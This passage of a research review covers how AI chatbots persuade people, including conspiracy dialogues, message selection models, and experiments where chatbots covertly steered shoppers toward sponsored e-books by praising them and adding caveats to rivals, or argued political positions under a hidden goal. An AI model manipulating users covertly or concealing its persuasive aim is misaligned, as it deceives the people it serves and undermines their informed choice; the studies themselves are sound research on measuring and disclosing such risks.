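Conspiracy believers did not react this way. According to *Just the Facts*, a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues found similar falls in belief whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* also covers this research. The label may explain the difference, since people might be as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine, but more willing to argue with another survey participant. Evidence may also matter less for a question about when to exercise. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

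The conspiracy dialogues were somewhat more persuasive for people who trusted AI more. The effect was about 2 points larger for each additional point on a seven-point trust scale. But even people with fairly low trust moved 10.7 points more than a control group, so deference to the AI cannot account for most of the change.

If people argue less with an AI, they raise fewer objections for it to answer. Being an AI could then make it more persuasive in conversation while making its ability to answer objections less useful. In the vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues, parents typed only about 63 words each, which is enough to raise one or two worries but hardly enough for a debate.

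### Could an article supply the same facts?

Many of the facts in these conversations were already in print, including the rod in the moon flag and the temperatures that steel reached in the World Trade Center, both of which GPT-4 discussed. Existing articles could also supply as much text. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, the length of a magazine article, which most adults could read in about ten minutes. The AI that tied with them wrote only about 350.

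Choosing the right article is harder because clicks rarely reveal a reader's reasons for a belief, but a system could ask for them. Participants in the conspiracy studies explained their reasons in writing before the AI replied, and a search engine could use the same explanation to search for the best existing reply. GPT-5.2 needed only this explanation to write the single message that lowered belief by almost 12 points.

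An article for a general audience would probably do somewhat worse than that message. It has to cover reasons that many readers don't hold, and it may give only a line to the reason that matters to a given reader. In *Just the Facts*, participants who were not persuaded complained of too little depth and evidence. Still, the vaccine leaflet and Walter's list of arguments about immigration did as well as a chatbot, though neither was tailored, so a general text can be good enough when people read it and its author knows the common objections.

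People who said they had already met many arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their minds as much after talking to the AI as people who had met few. This suggests that existing articles weren't supplying the same evidence as the AI, since people with more exposure should then have had less left to learn. But the researchers measured exposure with two rough questions, and the arguments people remembered could have come from a relative rather than a well-researched article. People who remembered those arguments as weak changed their minds less after talking to the AI.

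An experiment could settle much of this by giving some believers the best existing article for the reasons they had stated, and others a message that an AI writes for them. Both groups would read for the same length of time, and neither could reply. If belief fell equally in the two groups, writing new text would add little where good articles exist. If the AI's message reduced belief much more, the ranking system would be limited by the available articles, because it would already know what each reader believed and why.

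## What can a system that writes reach that a system that chooses cannot?

Even a ranking system that knew what each reader believed, and why, could only choose from existing articles. How much this limits the system depends on how quickly the best available article improves as the collection grows. A simple statistical model can illustrate this, but its formulas and invented numbers don't estimate how any real system performs.

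### The best of a thousand messages

Suppose a system has *N* messages on one subject. Their persuasive effects are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If the system can tell exactly how well each message works and shows the best one, the expected effect is

$$m + s \times E(N)$$

where $E(N)$ is how far the best of *N* messages lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for 10 messages, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

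The table assumes that the average message moves people by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point across messages. The middle column shows what a perfect selector would achieve. Real systems choose using scores that may be wrong, so the last column assumes scores that correlate 0.5 with the true effects. The top-scoring message then ranks first partly because it is persuasive and partly because it is overrated, so its expected gain over the average message is half that of a perfect selector.

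| Number of messages | Perfect selector | Selector with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 5.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 4.6 points |

The gains from a larger stock of messages shrink quickly. A perfect selector choosing from ten messages gains 1.5 points over a random message. Expanding the stock to 100 adds another point, and expanding it to 1,000 adds only 0.7 more. A better selector can make up for a much smaller stock, since a perfect selector with ten messages does about as well as the weaker one with a thousand.

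If the ranking score has a correlation of ρ with persuasive effect, the formula becomes $m + \rho \times s \times E(N)$, which can represent two explanations for weak feeds. In the fixed-stock explanation, *N* is too small or the messages are too poor. In the explanation from goals, ρ is close to zero, because a score that predicts clicks may have little to do with persuasion. If ρ is zero, the expected effect stays at *m*, or 3 points, however many messages the system has.

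Both assumptions about the messages can fail. A thousand posts that repeat the same ten arguments are worth little more than ten posts. But if a few messages are much better than a bell curve predicts, a large stock is worth more than the table suggests. Hewitt and colleagues measured modest variation between campaign advertisements. With their figures for the 2020 races below presidential level (mean 1.2 points, SD 0.5), a perfect choice from 1,000 advertisements would move people by about 2.8 points.

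### What writing changes in the sum

A system that writes can do better by raising the average quality of the messages. If its messages were one point better on average and it could choose among 100 of them, its best would score 6.5 points. A perfect selector would need more than 2,000 of the old messages to match that. But the system has to write well. A model that writes a single message that scores 5 points will beat the best of ten existing messages but lose to the best of a hundred. Writing is therefore most useful on subjects that few people have written about, whereas the official leaflets on the HPV vaccine may be hard to beat.

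Writing can also widen the spread of message effects. With an SD of 2 points instead of 1, the best of ten messages has an expected effect of 6.1 points, almost as much as the best of a thousand in the table. This only helps if the system can recognise the good drafts, because a first draft has the same average effect at either SD.

The remaining way to improve on the stock is to fit the message to the person. The effect of message *j* on person *i* can be written as

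$$m + a_j + b_{ij}$$

where $a_j$ is how much better the message is than average for people in general, and $b_{ij}$ is how well it suits this person. If the fit hardly varies, the same message is best for nearly everyone and a small stock is enough. If fit and general quality vary equally, a selector that knows only the general quality has a correlation of about 0.71 with the true effects, and its best choice from 100 messages yields 4.8 points instead of 5.5. Learning about the person could recover the difference without any new writing, provided that a suitable message exists. A writer could aim for a good fit directly.

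### How many replies does a conversation need?

The stock seems to run out much sooner in a conversation. If a person can make five kinds of reply at each of six turns, there are

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

possible paths, too many for anyone to script one by one. With seven turns, the average in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, there are 78,125. With ten, the maximum in those experiments, there are almost 9.8 million. A language model doesn't need a script for any of them.

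But an author may need far fewer answers than there are paths. If the right answer depends only on the objection a person has just raised, five answers cover all 15,625 paths. If it also depends on the objection before that, the author needs five answers for the first turn and 25 for the later ones, for a total of 30. The author needs the whole tree of 19,530 replies only if every earlier remark changes the best answer.

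Real people raise more than five objections, so whether a small set of prewritten answers is adequate depends on how many of those objections are common. Imagine 1,000 possible objections to a vaccine. If the second most common is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on, answers to the top ten cover only 39% of what people raise, leaving most people without an answer. If the second is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, answers to the top ten cover 94%, which is adequate.

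Some doubts that sound private are among the most common, including the mother's worry that the HPV vaccine is too new. Her reason was already on the list that Sehgal and colleagues gave to parents, and "has the vaccine been rushed?" was one of five headings that researchers used for doubts about COVID-19 vaccines.

### Chatbots that choose from stored answers

Before modern language models made it practical to write replies during a conversation, researchers built persuasive chatbots that chose from a fixed stock of arguments. *Developing a Conversational Agent's Capability to Identify Structural Wrongness in Arguments* describes one that tried to persuade people about eating meat. Its makers crowdsourced a list of arguments and counterarguments, gathering small contributions from many people, and the chatbot selected whichever argument related to a person's concerns.

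*Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) tested such a system on attitudes to genetically modified organisms (GMOs). One group used a chatbot to select the counterarguments most relevant to them. Another saw all the arguments and counterarguments at once, and a third read only that scientists agree GMOs are safe. Reading about the scientific consensus improved attitudes compared with a control message. The counterarguments improved attitudes much more in either format, and the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the full list.

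In *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022), people used the chatbot to find what concerned them. For three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether someone selected it was how negative their view on that point was initially. Choosing arguments that matched their concerns apparently gave no extra benefit, perhaps because people reading a list can also look for the part that matters to them. People also spent longer on the list than on the chatbot, and time spent helped explain the change in attitudes, so the extra reading time may have made up for the list being less focused.

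Some of the same researchers then built a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines for people in France. Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy* reports that the chatbot had answers to 51 common questions. The team compared 338 users with 305 people who read a brief paragraph. The number of users with positive views of vaccination rose by 37%. CNRS News' *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* reports that refusals fell by 20% and that attitudes in the control group hardly changed. Both percentages are relative changes. The share of users who did not intend to get vaccinated fell by 7 percentage points, from 36% to 29%.

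The French experiment had no group that saw all the answers at once, so it can't show whether choosing mattered. The control text was only about 90 words long and named no source, whereas the chatbot could tell users who had made it and why they should trust it.

Brand and Stafford designed their experiment to remove these differences. In May 2021, they recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against or neutral about COVID-19 vaccination. They adapted the French material into 20 written dialogues of 200 to 500 words, four under each of five headings: whether the vaccines were safe, effective, rushed, made by trustworthy people, and necessary. Half of the participants chose four dialogues, each from a different heading, and the other half got four at random. Everyone first read the same statement about who the researchers were and who funded them.

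| Group | Did not intend to get vaccinated, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chose their dialogues (357 people) | 194 (54%) | 167 (47%) |
| Got random dialogues (359 people) | 189 (53%) | 150 (42%) |

Choosing gave no advantage. Brand and Stafford estimate that its effect on the odds of a person becoming more willing to get vaccinated was between a 43% reduction and a 15% increase (an 89% interval), so a large benefit is unlikely. Attitudes towards the vaccines also improved about equally in the two groups. Because every participant got dialogues, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without them, but the comparison between the groups is still fair.

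This result is evidence that fit doesn't matter greatly, but weaker evidence than the table suggests. Participants given random dialogues had a one-in-five chance of seeing the one they would have most wanted, but a four-in-five chance of seeing one under the same heading. Participants who chose could pick only one dialogue per heading, so someone worried only about safety still had to read three about other things. The median participant spent four minutes on 800 to 2,000 words, so many probably skimmed. Participants who spent longer changed their attitudes more, but they may have already been more open to persuasion.

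The experiments on GMOs and COVID-19 vaccines suggest that a modest set of prepared answers can persuade people on a well-studied subject. They provide less evidence about unusual objections, because participants in both the French and the British vaccine studies could only pick questions from a menu and had no way to raise a worry that wasn't on it. A better test would let people type freely, send some the closest stored answer and others a newly written one, and compare how well each persuades people with common and rare objections.

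Experts can check stored answers before anyone reads them, and Brand and Stafford had an independent epidemiologist verify theirs. But stored answers go out of date. The researchers had to revise the French material to cover news about blood clots and the AstraZeneca vaccine, and anyone who asked about the clots before the revision would have got no answer. A language model with access to the news could respond the same day, though nobody would have checked what it wrote.

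### Live replies a month later

In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o persuaded people more than a 200-word message it had written. This comparison covered ten political issues. Measured directly against the control group, the message moved people by 6.1 points and the conversations moved them by 8.8. These measurements are a better guide than the roughly 7 and 10 points implied by the reported lead of 2.94 points, or 41%. A month later, the message still had an effect of 3.0 points and the conversations 3.2.

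A month later, the conversation's lead had shrunk by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2) and almost disappeared. The elaboration likelihood model predicts the opposite. The estimates after a month are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a remaining lead of about a point. GPT-4o also wrote half of the messages after reading the participant's opinion and reasons, so a system could have prepared only the other half in advance. Still, if the aim is to change what people believe a month later, this experiment gives little reason to prefer a live conversation to a good text that they read once.

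### Choosing among drafts written for one person

Hackenburg and colleagues combined writing and ranking by having a reward model pick each of a chatbot's replies from 12 drafts, or 20 in the last experiment. They trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they had measured people's opinions before and after. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from the part so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

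This raised the persuasive effect of open models, which the researchers had trained for general conversation themselves, by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. The small model Llama-3.1-8B went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o without this help. For models that developers such as OpenAI had already finished training, the average gain was only 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. The two experiments in that average found changes of −0.08 and +0.80 points, but the first was too imprecise to rule out a gain of about 0.8.

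The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no significant gain (0.26 points). Choosing among a model's drafts worked better than training it to imitate past successes.

The best-of-*N* model offers a possible explanation for the gains, although it treats each turn as a separate choice and ignores how turns in a real conversation affect one another. $E(N)$ is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so eight more drafts increase the gain from choosing by only 15%. The spread of the drafts and the accuracy of the scores matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that finished models gain less because their replies are more consistent, so there are fewer real differences between drafts for the reward model to detect. Less accurate scores for those models would also reduce the gain.

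The experiment probably understates what this method can do. All the drafts of a reply followed the same strategy instruction, so the reward model could not choose between, for example, a reply full of facts and a personal story. Hackenburg and colleagues expect choosing across strategies to work better. The gain also came with lower accuracy, as the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points with open models.

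The experiment shows that ranking can improve a system that writes, but the system wrote every draft for the conversation in progress. The experiment did not test the same reward model on choosing from old replies, so it doesn't show how much the fresh drafts contributed.

A reward model might also help an ordinary recommender. Testing every post in a survey would be far too expensive for a feed, but this reward model was trained on some conversations and then scored replies that nobody had tested. A platform could try the same with posts by measuring some readers' opinions before and after they read, then training a model to predict the change for untested posts. This would raise ρ in the formula without changing the stock. Posts by thousands of different people presumably vary much more than a dozen drafts by one chatbot, so accurate scores could be more useful there. The scores might also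 be less accurate, because the model would have no recent message from the reader to use.

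## What changes when the catalogue stays fixed and only the conversation is added?

Feeds and chatbots usually differ in both what they offer and how they offer it. Shopping makes these differences easier to separate, because a search page and a chatbot can sell the same goods. In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a fixed catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot tried to persuade them to choose particular books. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had already found that a GPT-4 shopping assistant could steer people towards one product, but in a much simpler setting.

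### Five ways to sell the same books

The catalogue contained 5,495 titles from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Their average price was $7.40. A retrieval program compared each request with the books' titles, authors, genres and descriptions, and returned the closest matches. On the search page, participants typed their own requests and could browse 50 results, ten to a page. In the chat, an AI model turned what they said into a request and showed them five books at a time.

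The program randomly marked a fifth of the books it returned as "sponsored", so the sponsored books suited the participants no better on average than the others. Someone unaffected by promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers promoted these books in five ways, each with about 400 participants.

- The search page put the sponsored books at the top of each page.
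- A neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- A persuasive chatbot had instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book without revealing that it was doing so. It wrote its own description of each book.
- A labelled version of the persuasive chatbot marked the sponsored books, and the researchers warned participants in advance that it would promote some titles.
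- A concealed version had instructions to persuade without arousing suspicion and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Said the recommendations seemed biased | Kept the book rather than take $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 22.3% | 37.6% |
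| Persuasive chatbot, labelled | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 39.9% | 38.7% |
| Persuasive chatbot, concealed | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 14.6% | 38.2% |

Putting a book first had little effect. The neutral chatbot's result was distinguishable from chance and the search page's was not, but the chatbot's 4.4-percentage-point lead over the search page was not statistically significant.

Arguing for the book had a much larger effect. If 20 of every 100 people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and the promotion put none of them off, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 41 of the other 80, or roughly half. The researchers randomly assigned chat participants to one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen), and found no significant differences between the models.

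The most informative comparison is between the neutral and persuasive chatbots. Both drew on the same catalogue, showed five books at a time and put the sponsored one first. They differed only in their instructions and in what they wrote, and the share of sponsored choices differed by 34 points.

### Praising one book and playing down four

Suppose a reader asks for a novel about the Second World War and mentions that she likes stories about sisters. The persuasive chatbot might call the sponsored novel an unforgettable story of two sisters that could have been written for her, and describe another as a solid war novel that starts slowly. This invented example uses the main techniques the researchers found in the transcripts.

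Salvi and colleagues defined eleven such techniques and had three AI models look for them in every book description from the persuasive conversations, counting a technique only when all three models agreed. In the unlabelled, unconcealed version, descriptions of sponsored books used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than descriptions of other books. They also referred to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often and were 67 words longer on average. Clearly false praise was rare. Descriptions of the other books included caveats or warnings 55 points more often than those of sponsored books, and were flat and minimal 42 points more often.

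How the chatbot treated the other books best predicted what people chose. Conversations that attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book were about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than conversations that treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of the rivals and 12 for references to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the chatbot chose its techniques during the conversation. Readers who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted it to dismiss the rest.

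Still, the pattern suggests that a chatbot has one advantage over a ranking alone, which can move a rival book down the page but can't give the reader a reason to reject it.

### Who noticed, and who minded

Labelling the sponsored books lowered the share of people who chose one by 5.7 percentage points. The drop was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so labels might still reduce that share noticeably. The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after finishing the others, and did not randomly assign people between these two versions and the original persuasive chatbot. Differences in who signed up could therefore have affected the comparison slightly.

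The concealed chatbot persuaded fewer people, but few people noticed the persuasion. It mentioned readers' tastes less often, and its descriptions of sponsored books were only 29 words longer than its descriptions of other books. About 15% of its users said the recommendations seemed biased, close to the 12% who said so about the search page.

The researchers also asked people who reported bias which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had reported no bias. The average score was 3% for the search page, 4% for the neutral chatbot, 18% for the persuasive one and 10% for the concealed one. Most people who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias could identify the sponsored books, so the low scores mainly reflect people who noticed nothing.

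The labelled version's score of only 35% is hard to take at face value. Everyone in that group had received a warning and could see the labels, yet 60% reported no bias. Some of them may have known which books were sponsored but not considered open advertising to be bias.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot must have created genuine interest, since people pushed into a choice they didn't want would have taken the dollar more often. This is reasonable evidence that the promoted books did not seem worse to the people who chose them. But participants had not read the books, so their choices can't show that the advice was good.

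The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let people reconsider. Of those who had kept their book, 26 of 152 in the persuasive chatbot's group and ten of 133 in the search group now took the dollar. Five people in each group switched from the dollar to the book. Most people stood by their decision, although learning the chatbot's aim bothered a minority. The labelled group reacted just as strongly as the unlabelled one, even though the label had already identified the books the chatbot was promoting.

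### What the fixed catalogue rules out

The search page could show every book that the persuasive chatbot sold, so a shortage of books can't explain why the search page did worse. In this experiment, the search page was limited by ranking books without conversation, and a larger catalogue would not have removed that limit.

However, the search page used a mild form of ranking. The researchers fixed the share of sponsored books at one in five, whereas a shop that controls its own listings can change that share. If three in five displayed books were sponsored, people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 60% of the time, without any persuasion. But the shop would have to leave out books that might suit the customer better. Epstein and Li's search experiments, which had large effects on opinion, similarly filled the first screen with pages from one side.

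The books in the catalogue also stayed the same, but the persuasive chatbot wrote new descriptions of them. In a political feed, the posts that a recommender ranks are themselves the arguments. The book experiment shows that persuasion can work without new products, but not that it can work without new arguments.

The experiment also doesn't show that the persuader needs a conversation. It didn't test a search page with a glowing paragraph about each sponsored book and a dull one about each of the others. In Hackenburg's study of political issues, a fixed text had about two-thirds or more of the immediate effect of a live dialogue. If the same held here, a fixed text would keep most of the chatbot's advantage. References to a reader's tastes might not require a conversation either, since a search request already reveals some of those tastes.

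Researchers could separate the effect of tailored text from the effect of conversation by adding two more search pages. One would show every visitor the same promotional text, written in advance. The other would show text that an AI writes after reading the visitor's search request. The difference between these two pages would measure the effect of tailoring the text to the request, and any remaining difference between the second page and the chatbot would measure what conversation adds.

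The low stakes also limit how far the result applies to persuasion in general. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost several times as much, so most evidently didn't care much which book they got. They chose only once, from a single kind of product, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. On the other hand, the chatbot had to promote randomly chosen books. An advertiser who promoted only books that suited the customer might do even better.

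A choice of novel is also easier to influence than a political belief. A reader has no party loyalty to one novel and has probably never heard the case against it. A small change in her preferences can also change her choice. If she would rate five novels 72, 71, 70, 69 and 68 out of 100, and the sponsored one is the 70, a description that adds three points to its rating makes it her first choice. A three-point shift in her opinion of a tax would rarely change her vote. The chatbot's 41-point lead over chance is therefore not directly comparable with the ten-point shifts in political opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because a small change in preferences could produce the larger number.

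### Choosing a night out by chat or by menu

The neutral chatbot's small effect suggests that a chat interface has little influence without a persuasive goal. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) tested whether such an interface helps people find what they want. In March and April 2026, they asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from about 4,000 New York City events listed on Ticketmaster.

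One group of 104 people had drop-down menus to filter events by date and type, plus a simple search box. Another 156 people had only a chatbot, and the remaining 102 had both. The chatbot could suggest only events from the catalogue and was not instructed to promote any of them. In a simulation, the three systems returned consistent listings for over 95% of requests.

The researchers measured how much people valued their chosen event by asking them to decide between a ticket and various amounts of cash, up to $50. One person in 20 received what they had picked in one randomly drawn decision, so answering honestly was in their interest.

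| Interface | Average value of the chosen event | Time spent searching | Satisfaction with the event (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | $27.93 | 2.75 minutes | 5.88 |
| Chatbot | $24.97 | 3.57 minutes | 5.32 |
| Both | $30.44 | 2.91 minutes | 6.04 |

People who had only the chatbot took longer and were less satisfied than the other two groups. They also valued their events less than people who had both tools did. They valued them $3 less on average than the filter group did, but that difference was not statistically significant.

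The chatbot did the most harm to people who started with no particular event in mind, about a third of the sample. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Allu and Kagan estimate that these people valued their events almost $16 less with the chatbot than with filters. Only around 35 to 55 of them used each interface, so the estimate is uncertain. People looking for a specific artist, venue or team did about as well with either tool.

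Allu and Kagan think the menus helped because they showed people what was available. The filters offered music, sports, and arts and theatre, whereas chatbot users started with an empty box and had to guess. One asked for events related to food, which was not a category in the catalogue. On average, chatbot users explored 1.1 of the three categories, compared with 1.9 for filter users, and made about twice as many requests for things the catalogue didn't contain.

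Chatbot users also spent 37% of their time typing and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for filter users. They were more likely to choose one of the first ten events they saw (63% against 49%). Allu and Kagan suspect that writing requests left people with less patience for browsing the results. Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences in behaviour can be attributed to the interface, but it doesn't follow that they led to worse choices. Some people may have stopped after ten events because their request had produced nothing better.

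The result didn't depend on which of three OpenAI models wrote the chatbot's replies, even though one was a year older than the newest. But the part of the system that searched the catalogue didn't change, so the newer models could improve only the wording. A model that searched the catalogue better, or began by telling people what was on offer, might do better.

In the book experiment, by contrast, people rated the neutral chatbot higher than the search page (4.2 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). Users of that search page also had to type, without the menus that seem to have helped people find events. This may explain why the two experiments' results differ, but neither experiment tested it.

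A format that serves users worse could still help someone who wants to influence them. People who see fewer alternatives and take one of the first suggestions should be easier to steer. The book experiment offers only weak support for this, because the neutral chatbot's small lead over the search page could have been due to chance.

### Looking up politics

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with search engines as sources of political information in a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral, and others used an ordinary search engine. Before and after their research, everyone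 rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four subjects, so the two they had not researched served as a comparison.

Research helped people tell true statements from false ones, and chatbots and search engines seemed to work about equally well. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The chatbots' additional effect was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues interpret this as no meaningful difference, but the interval extends well beyond the difference of up to 0.05 that they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than the search engine to roughly 50% more effective. People spent 18 minutes on research with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine.

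Researching a subject also moved people's political opinions slightly towards more progressive positions. The shift was about as large with existing web pages as with text that a model wrote in answer to the person's questions, although this estimate is imprecise too. Neither tool was set up to persuade, and both groups spent similar amounts of time on the task, so this is one of the few comparisons in which goals and attention were nearly equal.

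In separate trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people believed afterwards. This seems to conflict with the book experiment, where the instruction to persuade had a very large effect, and with the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which GPT-4o clearly shifted political opinions.

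The way the researchers measured persuasion may explain the conflict. GPT-4o argued for a random side, so it would have pushed some people towards a given statement and others away from it, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Participants were also trying to find out whether particular claims were true, which may have made them less receptive to general arguments. The book experiment avoided the first problem by recording whether each person chose the book the chatbot had promoted.

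*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, warns that the results could change as developers release new models. Many search engines also now show an AI-written summary with their results, so a new trial that sent people to an ordinary search engine would no longer compare AI-written text with only existing pages.

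## Does the dialogue's advantage hold outside arranged conversations?

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers paid people to talk with an AI about a subject the researchers had chosen. In ordinary use, people choose the subject themselves and may go weeks without mentioning politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a persuasive chatbot under those conditions, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups.

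- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's initial view of it, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. On a question with two answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

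The open conversation shifted participants' opinions on this policy, so stubborn opinions can't explain why the covert effect was small. There may have been no covert effect. If the three groups were equal in size and people's starting opinions explained half of the variation in their final ones, the margin of error would be about ±0.06 SD. By this rough calculation, the true covert effect is unlikely to be much above 0.09 SD, a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

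As in the feed experiments, the comparison does not measure the effect of anything the groups share, such as a lean in an ordinary chatbot's answers about the economy. The 0.034 SD is the effect of giving a chatbot a hidden goal, and the effect of using a chatbot at all could be larger or smaller.

### Rare exposure or covert argument?

The covert effect could be small because few people discussed the policy, because covert arguments are weak, or both. Let *p* be the share of users who discussed the policy with the chatbot, and *e* the average effect on those who did. The average effect across all users is then

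$$p \times e = 0.034 \text{ SD}$$

The table shows what *e* would have to be for different values of *p*.

| Share of users who discussed the policy | Effect on each of them | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 SD | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 SD | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 SD | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 SD | 9% |

If covert arguments worked as well as the open conversation, the result would mean that fewer than one user in ten discussed the policy. If every user discussed it, the covert arguments must have been very weak.

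This calculation changes if the effects of the covert exchanges faded before the eight weeks ended. If the exchanges were spread evenly over that period, the average one was about four weeks old by the end. Suppose their effects faded as fast as those in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where conversations kept about 40% of their effect after a month, and that Kalla measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. A covert exchange that was initially as persuasive as the open conversation would then have had an effect of only about 0.14 SD by the end. In that case, covert arguments could have been as persuasive as open ones even if about a quarter of users discussed the policy.

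A covert exchange is also likely to be brief. Suppose a woman asks the chatbot to explain a line on her payslip, and the answer includes two sentences against raising the minimum wage. When she closes the window, she has read only one or two claims, whereas an AI in an arranged conversation might make a dozen or more. The effect on her would be small even if secrecy made no difference.

Secrecy seems more likely to help a persuader than to hinder one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy positions, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they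 warned conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds, but their estimate ranged from an effect 6.1 points weaker to one 2.5 points stronger.

However, a persuader who wants to avoid suspicion may have to hold back. The chatbot in the book experiment persuaded fewer people when instructed not to arouse suspicion. A chatbot that has to fit its argument into an answer about something else faces a similar constraint.

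Rare and brief exposure therefore seems more likely than restraint to explain most of the gap, though restraint may explain some of it. Researchers could check this by arranging a conversation about the policy for every participant and having the AI argue openly with half of them and covertly with the rest. Exposure would then be equal, so any difference would come from the style of argument.

### Who answers a text from a chatbot?

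A political campaign can raise the subject itself instead of waiting for voters to mention it. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI agents that texted voters and could hold a conversation with anyone who replied. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. The company's own counts imply that about 1.2% of texts started a conversation.

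Suppose each of these conversations moved a voter by 10 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Averaged over all the texts, the effect would be

$$\frac{35{,}000}{3{,}000{,}000} \times 10 \approx 0.12 \text{ points per text}$$

The 10 points are an assumption taken from paid experiments, and the real conversations may have had a quite different effect. The average per voter would also be higher than the average per text if the firm texted some people more than once. If each voter got three texts, the average per voter would be about 0.35 points.

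The figures are similar for Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with the agent. That works out to 0.17 points per text on the same assumption.

The people who reply are unlikely to be typical voters. Some may already support the candidate, and others may want to complain. A partner at Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, compared with nine minutes in the British experiments. That would be 3,500 to 7,000 conversations. But an hour of texting includes a lot of waiting, partly because a second bot checks each of Vector's replies before it goes out.

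Vector has also trained its agent in deep canvassing, the listening-first technique that did worse in the British study than a plain instruction to persuade. Campaigns can also use the conversations to learn what voters care about, even if nobody changes their mind. Convos.ai scores each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that a campaign knows whom to contact again, and Parsi telephoned people whom the tool had rated as strongly opposed to him.

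### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), divides persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Most chatbot experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in the treatment group receives the message.

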